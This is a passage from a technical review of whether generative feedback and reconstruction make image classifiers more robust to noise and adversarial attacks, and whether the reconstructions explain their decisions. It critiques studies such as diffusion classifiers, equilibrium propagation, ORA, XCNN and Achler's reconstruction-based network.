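More recent generative classifiers use diffusion models, which remove noise from images and can be guided by a class label. The classifier adds known noise to the input, has the model predict that noise under each label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error. This also tests a class by reconstruction, but with a much better generator than a VAE. In 2023, Huanran Chen and others reported about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks with ε = 8/255, compared with 46% for Mądry and colleagues' network. In 2024, Chen and others proved for a related classifier that no change within an L2 distance of 0.5 could alter the answer for over 70% of CIFAR-10 test images. That distance is less than a third of the L2 distance allowed by a change of 8/255 per pixel. In 2025, Alexander Li, Ananya Kumar and Deepak Pathak found that diffusion classifiers rely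 less than discriminative ones on shortcuts such as a typical background, a result that concerns unfamiliar images rather than attacks. Diffusion classifiers still need a lot of computation, because the model has to run on many noise samples for every class it can't rule out early.

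## Control experiments on which part of the feedback does the work

A network with generative feedback usually has more weights than its plain counterpart, processes each image several times, and is trained with an extra loss. Any of these differences could make it more robust even if the reconstructions contribute nothing, which is what Tramèr and colleagues found for the generative classifier GBZ. Few experiments separate these explanations, and most of them use feedback that was not trained to reconstruct, so they mainly show how much robustness a network can gain without that training.

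### Feedback trained only to classify

The most carefully matched comparison comes from Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*. They trained small networks with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, running them for ten time steps per image. In every network, lateral connections gave each layer its own activity from the previous step. Half of the networks also had top-down feedback, in which two transposed convolutions enlarged the top layer's feature maps to the size of the first layer's, and another convolution merged them with the activity coming from the image. The networks classified the image at every step, and training rewarded only correct answers.

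The feedback path takes up 27.8% of a network's weights. To compensate, the group gave the networks without feedback more feature maps, which brought them to 1.57 million parameters, against 1.59 million with feedback. They call the networks without feedback "feedforward", but the lateral connections make these networks recurrent too. This makes the comparison fairer, because both kinds can make use of all ten steps. (The arithmetic isn't quite equal. By a rough count, a step with feedback takes about a fifth more.)

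They also varied dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off units, here half of them in every layer at each step. They trained ten networks of each of the four kinds from different random starting weights, so a lucky start is unlikely to explain the results. All four kinds reached about 70% accuracy on clean images, and the networks without feedback were slightly more accurate.

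| Training | Under Gaussian noise | Under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | Feedback networks did worse | Feedback networks did better at large ε |
| With dropout | Feedback networks were the best of all four kinds | Feedback networks were the best of all four kinds as ε grew |

Differences in size or in the number of steps can't explain these results, and neither can reconstruction, since none of the networks learned to reconstruct anything. Feedback alone isn't enough to make the networks robust to noise, but it helped against FGSM attacks even without dropout. Greco and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that they found no evidence that feedback by itself makes networks robust.

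The noise test was unusual because the networks received the image with new noise at every step. A network that combines evidence over time can average such noise away, but it can't do this with a single noisy photograph, which is what the Predify networks had to classify.

The group tested only FGSM, a weak single-step attack that provides poor evidence of robustness. It was also a transfer attack, not a white-box one, because the group computed the gradients on a separate two-layer network and showed the resulting images to all the others. At ε = 0.05, or nearly 13/255, the networks still classified roughly 34% to 40% of images correctly, and the four kinds differed by only a few percentage points. Some of that difference may reflect how closely each kind resembles the network used for the attack, which had no feedback.

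### Activity in fewer dimensions

Greco and colleagues suggest that feedback helps by confining the first layer's activity to fewer dimensions. This layer has 65,536 values in the feedback networks, but they don't vary independently. The intrinsic dimension is how many numbers are needed to locate any of the layer's activity patterns. If all the patterns lay along a curve, it would be one.

To estimate the dimension d of the activity patterns, the group took the pattern for each image, found the two most similar patterns among the other images, and divided the larger distance by the smaller. The share of patterns for which this ratio exceeds r is about 1/r^d, so the group could estimate d from the spread of the ratios. For example, a quarter of the ratios are above 2 in two dimensions, but only about one in a thousand is in ten dimensions. The estimates were a few dozen at most for clean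 and attacked images, and up to a few hundred for noisy ones.

In networks with both feedback and dropout, merging the feedback with the activity from the image lowered the activity's dimension for clean, noisy and attacked images. Without dropout, merging lowered it only for noisy images. The proposed explanation is that noise or an attack pushes activity in directions that ordinary images don't use, and feedback pulls it back. This is close to the Toulouse group's account of Predify, except that here the effect arose from training for classification.

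On noisy images, the merged activity had more dimensions in feedback networks trained with dropout than in those trained without it, although the networks with dropout were more accurate. This doesn't fit the idea that compact activity makes these networks robust. The evidence is also only a correlation, because nobody changed the number of dimensions independently to see whether robustness changed too. Compact activity may therefore be a by-product of whatever makes these networks robust.

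### Repeated passes with the feedback masked

Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, tested more directly whether iterations or feedback produce the gains. Their design runs a whole network five times. Part of the output goes to the classifier, and the rest joins the image as input for the next pass. Each pass adds to a running total, with weights that shrink from 1 to 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02. If the passes produce updates of similar size, nearly two thirds of the final total comes from the first, before there is any useful feedback. The network is trained only with the task loss, so this feedback isn't generative either.

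The control sets v to zero after the first pass but keeps the number of passes, parameters and operations the same. Calhas and Oliveira trained the networks on clean medical images and measured the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives some of the results.

| Test images | Plain ResNet-50 | Feedback masked | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.771 | 0.862 | 0.881 |
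| Skin | 0.919 | 0.915 | 0.892 |
| Retina | 0.707 | 0.725 | 0.722 |
| Retina, darkened | 0.623 | 0.643 | 0.663 |
| Retina, reduced contrast | 0.633 | 0.626 | 0.648 |
| Retina, Gaussian noise | 0.701 | 0.692 | 0.691 |

On the breast images, more than four fifths of the improvement over the plain network remained when feedback was turned off (masked). Across all five clean datasets, feedback made no difference on average. It helped more on corrupted retinal images, where it beat the masked version on seven of eight kinds of corruption, by 0.009 on average. Calhas and Oliveira report that feedback's overall advantage is statistically significant (p = 0.015), but don't make clear which datasets the test included. The same test on all 13 published averages gives a p-value of about 0.07, and nine of the 13 come from the same retinal photographs.

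The control is also weaker than it looks. According to the published equations, only v changes from one pass to the next, so with v fixed at zero, the masked network repeats the same computation on every pass after the first. The control therefore rules out parameter count and number of operations as explanations for the remaining advantage, but not the possibility that any kind of memory between passes would help as much. The lateral connections in the study by Greco and colleagues test that possibility better.

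A separate experiment on ImageNet, with pictures reduced to 64×64 pixels, used Gaussian noise in both training and testing. The feedback network was more accurate at every noise level. But its accuracy fell by 14 points, from 41.8% without noise to 27.8% at the highest level, while the plain network's fell by 10.3 points, from 36.3% to 26.0%. Feedback therefore improved accuracy on small pictures but did not reduce the accuracy lost to noise. On retinal images, where training used no noise, the feedback network did worse than the plain one only under Gaussian noise. Calhas and Oliveira report no adversarial attacks.

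In an earlier paper, *Deep Recurrence for Dynamical Segmentation Models* (2025), Calhas and Oliveira found a much larger gap on an artificial task, outlining polygons in noisy images. The F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.84 with feedback and 0.32 without. However, the network without feedback made only one pass, so this result can't separate the effect of feedback from that of iteration.

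Other work suggests that iteration can help without any reconstruction. In *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025), a recurrent network run for 24 iterations was more accurate on corrupted CIFAR images than a feedforward network of equal computational depth, even though the recurrent network had a sixth as many parameters. Computational depth alone therefore does not explain the gain, and reusing the same layers seems to matter.

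The evidence that iteration protects against attacks is less clear. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) tests RAFT, a network that can refine its output any number of times. More refinement made RAFT more robust to white-box PGD, but not to transferred adversarial examples or to an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. If refinement had removed adversarial examples, those attacks should have become less successful too. This suggests that at least part of the gain is gradient masking.

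### Symmetric feedback that settles

Equilibrium propagation is a method for training networks in which activity passes up and down between layers until it stops changing. Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, were the first to attack such networks. Neighbouring layers use the same weights in both directions, as in CNN-F. Suppose an image contributes 0.6 to a lower unit, which is connected with weight 0.5 to an upper unit. The lower unit raises the upper one to 0.3. The upper unit then feeds back 0.15, which raises the lower one to 0.75, and so on until they settle at 0.8 and 0.4. Physicists would call such a resting point a low-energy state, hence the name "energy-based model".

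In training, the network first settles on its own. It then settles twice more, once with its output nudged slightly towards the correct label and once with it nudged slightly away. The difference between the two nudged states determines how each weight changes. The feedback adds to the activity below instead of predicting it, and no loss compares the two.

The group compared these networks with plain and adversarially trained ones. All the networks had four convolutional layers and a final readout layer, and the group averaged the results over five training runs. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including automatically tuned versions of PGD. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark in this field. Square, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, uses only the network's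 outputs.

| Attack | Plain network | Adversarially trained | Equilibrium propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 64% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 1/255 | 38% | 57% | 51% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 3/255 | 15% | 51% | 27% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | 7% | 26% | 6% |
| Square, ε = 8/255 | 12% | 38% | 24% |

The settling network is clearly more robust than the plain one at small ε. At 8/255, its advantage disappears under AutoAttack but not under Square. Mansingh and colleagues describe its robustness as comparable to that of adversarially trained networks. This description fits the Square results on CIFAR-10 (47%, against 50% and 55% for two adversarially trained networks) much better than the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-100.

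On CIFAR-10, the settling network's published accuracies are identical under AutoAttack and under a PGD attack that measures changes to the image differently, which looks like a copying error. The adversarially trained network scores higher under the weakest attack than on clean images, so the clean and attacked figures may not come from the same evaluation.

The checks for gradient masking are more reassuring. The group ran PGD through 10 to 70 settling steps. With more steps, the attack became more successful, then levelled off. If settling hid the gradients, more steps should have made the network look more robust. Square also did less damage than AutoAttack, as expected when gradients are useful.

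Reconstruction can't explain these gains, because the settling networks never learned to reconstruct anything. The comparison rules out little else, because the networks had the same number of layers and the same data but differed in learning rule, number of iterations and use of batch normalisation, as well as in feedback. Settling alone doesn't seem to be enough for robustness, since Mansingh and colleagues note that deep equilibrium models, which also settle to a fixed point, aren't robust without additional measures.

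*Distilled Feedforward Networks Are As Robust as Energy-Based Models*, a follow-up from the same group, provides a more informative control. The group trained ordinary feedforward networks to copy the final activity of the settling networks. The copies were much faster and about as robust to white-box attacks, black-box attacks and natural corruptions. Feedback may have been needed to learn these features, but the copies evidently used them without it, so their robustness didn't come from repeatedly correcting the image.

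### One path for learning and reconstruction

Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like Flexible Visual Inference by Harnessing Feedback-Feedforward Alignment*, studied feedback that does learn to reconstruct the image. Their method builds on feedback alignment, an older alternative to backpropagation that sends error signals down through fixed random weights. The forward weights still learn from these signals. Toosi and Issa made the feedback weights trainable. These weights carry the classification errors that train the forward weights, and they also learn to rebuild the image from the ten class outputs. The forward weights carry the reconstruction errors that train the feedback weights.

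The same architectures were trained with backpropagation, reconstructing feedback and fixed random feedback, all without noise in the training data. On noisy MNIST digits, the network trained with reconstructing feedback was more accurate than the one trained with backpropagation. The network trained with fixed random feedback was also more robust, although random feedback doesn't reconstruct anything, so reconstruction isn't necessary for the gain. The test used only the forward path, so the gain must come from how each method shaped the forward weights, not from correction by repeated passes.

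Toosi and Issa also report greater robustness to FGSM, but they didn't compute the attack the same way for all three networks. For the backpropagation network they used the true gradient. For the other two they sent the error through the learned or random feedback weights, which gives only an approximation of the gradient. Suppose a score is the first pixel minus the second. The best attack lowers the first by ε and raises the second by ε, which reduces the score by 2ε. An attacker who wrongly believes that both weights are positive lowers both pixels by ε and leaves the score unchanged. The networks with separate feedback may therefore have looked robust only because the attack changed the pixels in the wrong direction.

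Toosi and Issa did run the feedback in other experiments, replacing the image with its reconstruction and classifying again. The network kept its accuracy on noisy digits over several rounds. It could also fill in digits partly hidden by a black square, though Toosi and Issa judged these completions mainly by eye. They limited these experiments to MNIST because both their method and random feedback did worse than backpropagation on CIFAR-10.

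### The missing control

None of these studies isolates the effect of reconstruction on robustness to attack. The comparison by Alamia and colleagues comes closest. Networks with feedback trained to reconstruct withstood noise better than those with feedback trained to classify, but their forward weights also differed. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that keeps the network, parameters and iterations the same, switches only the reconstruction loss on or off, and then attacks each version with a method designed for it.

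Predify's design would make such a control experiment fairly easy. Researchers could freeze the forward weights of a trained classifier and add identical feedback connections to two copies of it. They would train both sets of feedback for classification, add a reconstruction loss to only one, and repeat this from several random starts. A third copy could learn to rebuild a randomly chosen different image, to check whether any additional loss of similar strength has the same effect. If the copy that rebuilds the right image were no harder to attack than the other two, its reconstructions might still be worth looking at, but they wouldn't be the reason for its robustness.

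## Networks in which a reconstruction selects what the classifier sees

A Predify network's reconstructed image would barely change if the class label were wrong, and CNN-F's switches can produce a fair likeness of the input whatever the label. A generated picture more plausibly explains an answer if the network has to use the picture to reach it. Some designs therefore place a generated picture between the input image and the classifier, and one recognizes images entirely by reconstructing them. Their designers mostly wanted networks that people could inspect, or models of human vision, and tested resistance to noise more than resistance to attack.

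### A heatmap as the classifier's only input

The simplest arrangement is XCNN, which Tavanaei (2020) described in *Embedded Encoder-Decoder in Convolutional Networks Towards Explainable AI*. An encoder compresses the image, and a decoder expands the result into a single-channel heatmap. A tanh function keeps its values between −1 and 1. An ordinary classifier, such as VGG16, then receives the heatmap instead of the image.

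XCNN's encoder-decoder and classifier learn together from class labels, without data marking where the objects are. If the classifier does better when the heatmap highlights a dog and stays flat over the grass, backpropagation adjusts the encoder and decoder to produce such a map. The loss doesn't compare the heatmap with the image, so the heatmap is not strictly a reconstruction, and the decoder carries no feedback from the classifier. XCNN is useful here because it tests whether a heatmap explains a decision better when the decision depends entirely on it.

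The network computes the heatmap from the image alone, so the heatmap can't hold more information about the label than the image does, contrary to what Tavanaei argues. It can only make that information easier to use, and it may lose some. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, while a single-channel map of the same height and width has 1,024.

XCNN lost little accuracy. On MNIST, whose images have only one channel, it did about as well as a plain network. On CIFAR-10 it was 2.80 percentage points less accurate than VGG16 on validation images and 0.71 points less on training images. On Tiny ImageNet the differences were 2.77 and 0.45 points.

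The evidence that the heatmaps locate objects is much weaker. Tavanaei compared them by eye with the output of seven other methods and judged that XCNN and two of the others located the objects best. The other seven were applied to a separate VGG16, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the network. For a few pictures he also kept the map values above 0.5 and drew a box around the largest remaining region, but he notes that this doesn't work well in general. He gives no score for how well the boxes or heatmaps overlap with the objects.

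Everything XCNN's classifier sees passes through the heatmap, but this doesn't guarantee that people can interpret it. Adding a 1×1 convolution, which combines channels at each position, alongside the encoder-decoder raised validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points but degraded the heatmaps. Training rewards a map that the classifier can use, whether or not it makes sense to a person. The classifier also has many layers of its own and could ignore a bright region or rely on a faint one, so the heatmap limits what the classifier can use but doesn't show which parts it does use.

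### Recognition as a search for labels

*A Flexible Online Classifier using Supervised Generative Reconstruction During Recognition* (Achler, 2011, revised 2012) describes a network with no separate classifier. The network recognizes an input by searching for the labels that best reconstruct it. An ordinary linear classifier computes Y = WX, where X lists the features of the input, Y the activity of each label, and W the learned weights. Achler's network instead stores a matrix M of the features expected for each label, so that MY is a reconstruction of the input. It keeps M fixed and adjusts Y to reduce ‖X − MY‖².

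One way to do this is to repeatedly update Y in proportion to Mᵀ(X − MY), which carries the remaining error back up through the same weights. (The published equation has the opposite sign, which would make the error grow.) This update is essentially Predify's error-correction term without a forward drive.

Achler illustrates the idea with two labels and four features:

| Label | Wheels | Horizontal lines | Handlebars | Seat |
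|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unicycle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the input is a unicycle, (1, 0, 0, 1). If these expectations served as ordinary forward weights, "bicycle" would score 3 and "unicycle" 2, because a bicycle has more wheels. The search avoids this mistake. Achler's other update rule, regulatory feedback, divides each actual feature by its reconstructed value. It then multiplies each label's activity by the average of these ratios, weighted by that label's expectations. With both labels starting at 1, the reconstruction has three wheels and two seats, so the ratios for those features are 1/3 and 1/2. The ratios for horizontal lines and handlebars are zero. "Bicycle" falls to (2/3 + 1/2)/5 = 0.23 and "unicycle" to (1/3 + 1/2)/2 = 0.42. After the next round, "bicycle" is at 0.18 and "unicycle" at 0.56, and they eventually settle at 0 and 1.

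M helps with explanation because people can read it directly. It shows that a bicycle has two wheels, and adding a rollerblade with four wheels only requires a new row. The forward weights that solve the same problem are harder to read. They are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2 for the bicycle, and 0.2, −0.6, −0.6 and 0.8 for the unicycle, and adding the rollerblade changes all eight.

However, M describes what each label stands for, while W shows which features separate the labels. W counts handlebars against a unicycle with a weight of −0.6, which is closer to a reason for choosing between labels than the zero that M has for a unicycle's handlebars. Achler's network compares the labels during its search, so a person would have to follow the search to see why one label won.

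The reconstruction in this model lies on the path to the decision in the fullest sense, since the answer is whichever set of labels rebuilds the input best. But the published tests are small. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Pattern Recognition and Symbolic Representation Within Neural Networks* (Achler, 2012), two classes of points lie on either side of a straight line, with 400 points for training and 100 for testing. Achler set M to the average of each class, which took 0.02 seconds, against about 18 seconds to train a perceptron, a simple linear classifier. Neither method made errors except on points that fell on the line itself. The search was slower at test time, taking about 0.2 seconds for all the test points against 0.001. (The paper calls this over 20 times slower, but its own times give a factor of 200.)

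The equal accuracy is partly due to the choice of line, which suits averaging. The class averages, (0.36, 0.69) and (0.66, 0.33), are nearly mirror images across the diagonal, and averaging puts the boundary almost exactly there. If the true boundary were three times as steep and the points were evenly spread over the square, averaging would produce a line with a slope of about 1.6 and misclassify roughly 14% of the points. A perceptron could still learn the true boundary. Achler also reports correct recognition of up to 200 random patterns, as long as there are more features than patterns. In *A Flexible Online Classifier*, with 26 patterns of 512 features, the search took longer when two patterns were similar, as recognition does in people. None of these tests involved photographs or attacks.

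### Converting an ordinary network

In a later interview with Computer Vision News (2017), Achler made the broader claim that his company, Optimizing Mind, could convert any feedforward network to his form, keep its performance and explain what it was doing. He said users would see the ideal pattern that each layer detects and which parts of an input the network accounts for well or badly. His patent application, *Systems and methods to demonstrate confidence and certainty in feedforward ai methods* (2020), describes converting a trained network into a "mathematically equivalent second network" to find what influences recognition in the original.

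This works for a single linear layer. M is then the pseudoinverse of W, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square, and minimising the squared error gives the same Y as ordinary multiplication. Deep networks are harder to convert because ReLU and pooling discard information. Inverting the linear part of each layer would still give a pattern in the layer below, but not a unique picture of the input. This is why CNN-F copies its switches from the forward pass.

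Optimizing Mind's public demonstration, *Short Technical Video*, uses a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier than a deep network, trained on MNIST. According to the company, the conversion revealed that the classifier was focusing on pixels outside the area where digits normally appear. Those pixels are blank in most MNIST images, and in a linear classifier a pixel of value zero adds nothing to the score, however large its weight. The demonstration may therefore show more about what could influence the classifier than about what usually does, though that could still be a useful warning. If the classifier was linear, its weights could also have been displayed as a picture without any conversion.

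The converted network's reconstruction also plays no part in the original network's decision. The converted network classifies an image by rebuilding it, while the original multiplies weights and never computes the reconstruction, even if the two networks agree on every image.

### Rebuilding the object and looking again

Achler told Computer Vision News that he would like to add spatial attention, so that feedback could determine which part of an image the network processes next. Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky developed a network of this kind in *Reconstruction-guided attention improves the robustness and shape processing of neural networks* (2022). They published the full account as *The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition* (2024).

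Their model, ORA (object reconstruction-guided attention), is a capsule network, with 16 numbers per class in the version for digits, and learns both to classify and to reconstruct. It differs from earlier capsule networks at test time, when it uses its reconstructions as follows:

1. It computes the features of the image and a vector for every class.
2. It rebuilds the image from each class's vector and weakens the connections to classes that rebuild it badly. It does this three times in each pass.
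3. It takes the reconstruction from the strongest class and turns it into a mask by setting pixels below a threshold to 0 and the rest to 1. For digits the threshold is 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. It applies the mask and runs the network again, until it is confident enough or has made five passes.

Step 2 is called feature binding. The published algorithm scales the scores so that the best reconstruction gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then raises every score below 0.5 to 0.5. If the reconstruction errors for "3", "5" and "4" are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, the "3" scores 1 and the other two score 0.5. The algorithm multiplies this score by a second score, which measures how well the features agree with the class, so a poor reconstruction weakens a class but never eliminates it.

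Ahn and colleagues describe step 4 inconsistently. They say the mask filters noise out of the image, which would leave the original pixels visible wherever the object seems to be. But in their Methods section, they multiply the mask by the reconstruction. The next pass would then classify the reconstruction with its faint parts removed, and would lack any detail that the first 16 numbers didn't encode. The difference matters for an explanation because later passes can check the hypothesis against the original pixels only if the mask is applied to the image.

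### Corrupted digits

MNIST-C contains handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog. Ahn and colleagues trained all their networks on clean digits and averaged the results over five training runs. They also reported separate results for eight corruptions that mainly affect shape.

| Network | All 15 corruptions | Shape corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ORA, 18-layer encoder | 91.8% | 96.2% |
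| ORA, 2-layer encoder | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Plain network, 18 layers | 81.9% | 86.4% |
| Plain network, 2 layers | 88.9% | 91.8% |
| Capsule network | 75.1% | 81.9% |

The best ORA beats the best plain network by 2.9 points. When both use the 18-layer encoder, ORA leads by almost 10 points, but with the 2-layer encoder it is slightly behind across all corruptions. Feedback therefore helped much more with an encoder that performed poorly under corruption without it. ORA also has more parameters, 4.6 million against 2.8 million in the 18-layer comparison.

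The capsule network learned to reconstruct digits but didn't use the reconstructions as feedback, and it did worst. Removing parts of ORA itself is a better control. Accuracy fell by more than 6% without the spatial mask. Removing feature binding hardly changed accuracy, but the network needed more passes. The mask therefore matters more for accuracy than feature binding does, though the experiment doesn't show that the mask has to come from a reconstruction. Comparing it with a mask made by blurring the input and removing its faint parts would help test this.

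The mask doesn't seem to need much detail either. In another test, the group trained ORA to reconstruct only the coarse shapes in an image, and the model recognised corrupted digits about as well as before. Fine strokes may make a reconstruction more convincing to a viewer while contributing little to the model's classification.

Ahn and colleagues give two very different figures for how often the mask corrects a mistake. One is that it recovers the right digit in over 90% of the cases where the network started with a wrong one. The other is that it corrects a wrong answer in about 6% of trials, rising to 40% under fog. If the 6% refers to all trials, it fits the ablation well.

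ORA's reconstruction has little effect on how the network classifies easy digits. It has more effect on hard images, which are also the ones people are most likely to want explained. In most cases the network was confident after one pass, so no mask affected its answer, and it averaged 1.4 passes on the shape corruptions. Feature binding does use the reconstructions in the first pass, but removing it made little difference to accuracy with the 18-layer encoder.

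### Comparisons with people

To compare ORA with human vision, Ahn and colleagues chose 480 corrupted digits that ORA had classified correctly in one pass, in two or three, or in four or five. More than 140 students pressed a key as soon as they recognised each digit and then typed it. Their average times for the three groups were 985, 1,170 and 1,265 milliseconds. Across individual images, human times had a modest correlation of 0.33 with ORA's passes, so the number of passes accounts for about 11% of the variation in human times. A plain network's uncertainty might predict the times equally well, but the paper does not report that comparison.

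In a second experiment, the group selected 120 images on which ORA and the plain network had made different mistakes, and asked 184 students which mistake a person would be more likely to make. ORA sometimes joined specks of noise into a stroke and read a 4 as a 9, or treated a zigzag line as part of a 1 and answered 7. The students chose ORA's mistake more often for all six kinds of corruption tested, by about two to one under fog. The experiment measured which errors people find believable but didn't compare the networks' errors with those that people actually made, so it doesn't establish the paper's stronger claim that ORA and people share the same pattern of errors.

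When ORA draws a stroke that isn't in the image, the reconstruction can give a viewer a plausible explanation for the wrong answer, as when it shows an added top of a 9. This is probably the best argument for using ORA's reconstructions as explanations, though nobody tested whether removing the added stroke would restore the right answer.

### Photographs and later work

For photographs, Ahn and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck. A separate segmentation model outlined the object in each training image, and ORA learned to rebuild only the pixels inside the outline. This avoids the difficulty that capsule networks and ABS had with backgrounds. Its reconstructions show rough shapes without texture.

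On ImageNet-C, ORA and a plain ResNet-50 were similarly accurate when the corruption was mild. Under heavier corruption, ORA was more than 7% better on average and up to 35% better with Gaussian noise, though the ResNet did better on pixelated images. The group trained each network only once. ORA also had 67 million parameters to the ResNet's 24 million, and only ORA was trained with the outlines. Training with the outlines might have helped as much without reconstruction, so the results on photographs are weaker evidence that reconstruction helps than the results on digits.

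The comparison also includes no adversarial attacks on ORA. ORA was more accurate on MNIST-C than networks with adversarial training, but MNIST-C contains ordinary corruptions, not attacks. The thresholded mask would complicate a gradient-based attack because its values jump between 0 and 1.

Ahn and colleagues present ORA as the first network to use reconstruction for attention while classifying. This claim seems too strong, because Shi, Song and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a similar approach in *Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction*. Their network groups related features through recurrent connections that settle into a stable pattern, and a penalty on the number of active features makes the main objects stand out. Research on top-down attention now also covers cluttered scenes. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent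 gating* tests a network on composites of MNIST digits and of everyday photographs, using tasks based on known findings about human attention.

### Finer heatmaps without a generative model

In *Top-Down Networks* (2020), Lelekas, Tomen and colleagues claimed better explanations and more robustness without training the network to reconstruct anything. "Top-down" here refers to resolution. An ordinary convolutional network starts with the full image and ends with small, coarse feature maps. Theirs starts with a blurred, shrunken copy of the image, then enlarges the feature maps and adds sharper copies of the image at later layers. Activity still runs only once from input to answer.

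The last feature maps have the same resolution as the image, so a Grad-CAM heatmap made from them is much finer than usual. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the heatmaps highlighted details such as a dog's spots or the cross on a church. However, the network was about 4% less accurate than the ordinary ResNet18 it was based on.

Lelekas and colleagues tested the heatmaps numerically on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where a brightness threshold of 0.2 separates the object from the black background. They measured precision, the share of the highlighted area that lies on the object, and recall, the share of the object that the heatmap covers. Over four training runs, the coarse-to-fine network had higher precision than the ordinary network on both datasets. Its recall was slightly lower on Fashion-MNIST, where the ordinary network's broad heatmaps covered more of the large garments.

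Much of the gain in precision could come from resolution alone. If one cell of a coarse heatmap covers 4×4 pixels and a stroke two pixels wide runs straight through it, at most half of the highlighted pixels can lie on the digit, even if the network used the right feature. CNN-F's Grad-CAM maps narrowed over the iterations, but it is similarly unclear whether a tighter heatmap reflects a better decision. In both networks, the heatmap is also calculated afterwards and does not affect the decision, although the feature maps it summarises do.

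Lelekas and colleagues tested robustness with Foolbox, a library of ready-made attacks, using its default settings. They ran each attack three times, kept the worst result, and plotted the loss of accuracy against the size of the change. The coarse-to-fine networks withstood most attacks based on noise or blur better than ordinary networks did, but had no advantage against attacks that shift or rotate the image. They probably did better against noise and blur because blurring the first inputs removes fine-grained changes before they can spread through the network.

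In a further experiment that fits this account, the group gave the altered image to only one of the network's three inputs and the clean image to the others. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network was most vulnerable through the sharpest input, which is not blurred. A version of ResNet32 with more filters at the fine scales lost most of its advantage against noise. An attacker who knew the design could concentrate on the sharp input or use smooth changes that survive blurring. The default attacks were not specifically designed to do either.

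## Whether a reconstruction shows why the network decided

Feedback networks produce pictures with quite different contents, although their designers tend to call all of them reconstructions. A picture may show:

- what a layer retained of this particular image
- what the network expects members of a class to look like
- where the expectation and the image disagree
- how any of these change over the iterations

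| System | Retained by a layer | Expected of a class | Disagreement | Change over iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-F | Yes, mainly through the switches | Only as a mixture of all classes | Yes | Yes |
| Predify | Yes, for every block | No | Yes, for every block | Yes |
| Capsule networks | Mixed with the class | Mixed with the image's details | Yes, for each class | No |
| ABS | No | Yes, as the best-fitting example | Yes, and it decides the answer | No |
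| ORA | Mixed with the class | Mixed with the image's details | Yes, for each class | Yes, if it needs several passes |
| Achler's network | No | Yes, as a list of features | Yes | Yes |

A strap in a capsule network's reconstruction of a sandal may be there because the image had one or because most sandals do, and the viewer can't tell which. The difference between the image and its reconstruction comes closer to explaining the decision when the system measures it separately for each class, because the viewer can then see that the "boot" reconstruction lacks the straps and the "sandal" reconstruction has them. Predify's errors show only which parts of the image its feedback can't reconstruct.

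What a layer retains also has little to do with how well the network decides. In *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks to tell points inside nine separate discs from points in the region around them. They then ran the networks backwards from the labels and measured how far the results lay from real examples. Every network had at least 99.9% accuracy, but networks that merged the discs in later layers tended to reconstruct better (a correlation of −0.58 between the depth of merging and the reconstruction error). On MNIST, the networks had at least 95% accuracy, but Shaw and colleagues left out the reconstructions because they were too unstable or poor.

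### A clear picture of something that doesn't matter

Suppose unit a responds to pointed ears, unit b responds to grass, and the score for "cat" is 3a + 0b. On a photograph of a cat on a lawn, a is 2 and b is 5, so the score is 6. A decoder that receives both units reconstructs a picture with a clear lawn and fainter ears. Setting b to zero removes the lawn from the picture but leaves the score at 6, whereas setting a to zero reduces the score to zero but leaves most of the picture intact.

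Training a decoder to reconstruct makes this outcome likely. Leaving out b gives a squared error of 25, but leaving out a gives only 4. A decoder with limited capacity therefore learns to reconstruct the grass accurately first. Backgrounds in photographs caused a similar problem for ABS.

The gradient of the score gets this case right, since it is 3 for a and 0 for b. But *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) showed that gradients can change even when the network's answers don't. Suppose the only other class is "dog", with a score of a, so the scores are 6 and 2. Adding 10b to both makes them 56 and 52. The probabilities stay the same, because the softmax depends only on the difference between scores. But the gradient of the "cat" score is now (3, 10), so grass dominates it. By adding the same function of the image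 to every score, an engineer could make each class's gradient look like almost anything without changing any answers.

When the switches are fixed, CNN-F's template for a class is the gradient of that class's score, up to a constant. One template alone may therefore show something that raises every class's score equally. Subtracting the "dog" gradient (1, 10) from the "cat" gradient (3, 10) gives (2, 0), which removes the grass because it raises both scores equally. The difference between two templates therefore explains a choice between their classes better than either template alone.

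### Pictures that ignore the answer

Some older visualisation methods can produce convincing pictures that have almost nothing to do with the network's decision. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation work backwards from a class score through a trained network to the pixels. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at units that ReLU switched off in the forward pass. DeconvNet instead blocks negative signals in the backward pass, and guided backpropagation applies both rules. Both methods produce much cleaner pictures than a plain gradient.

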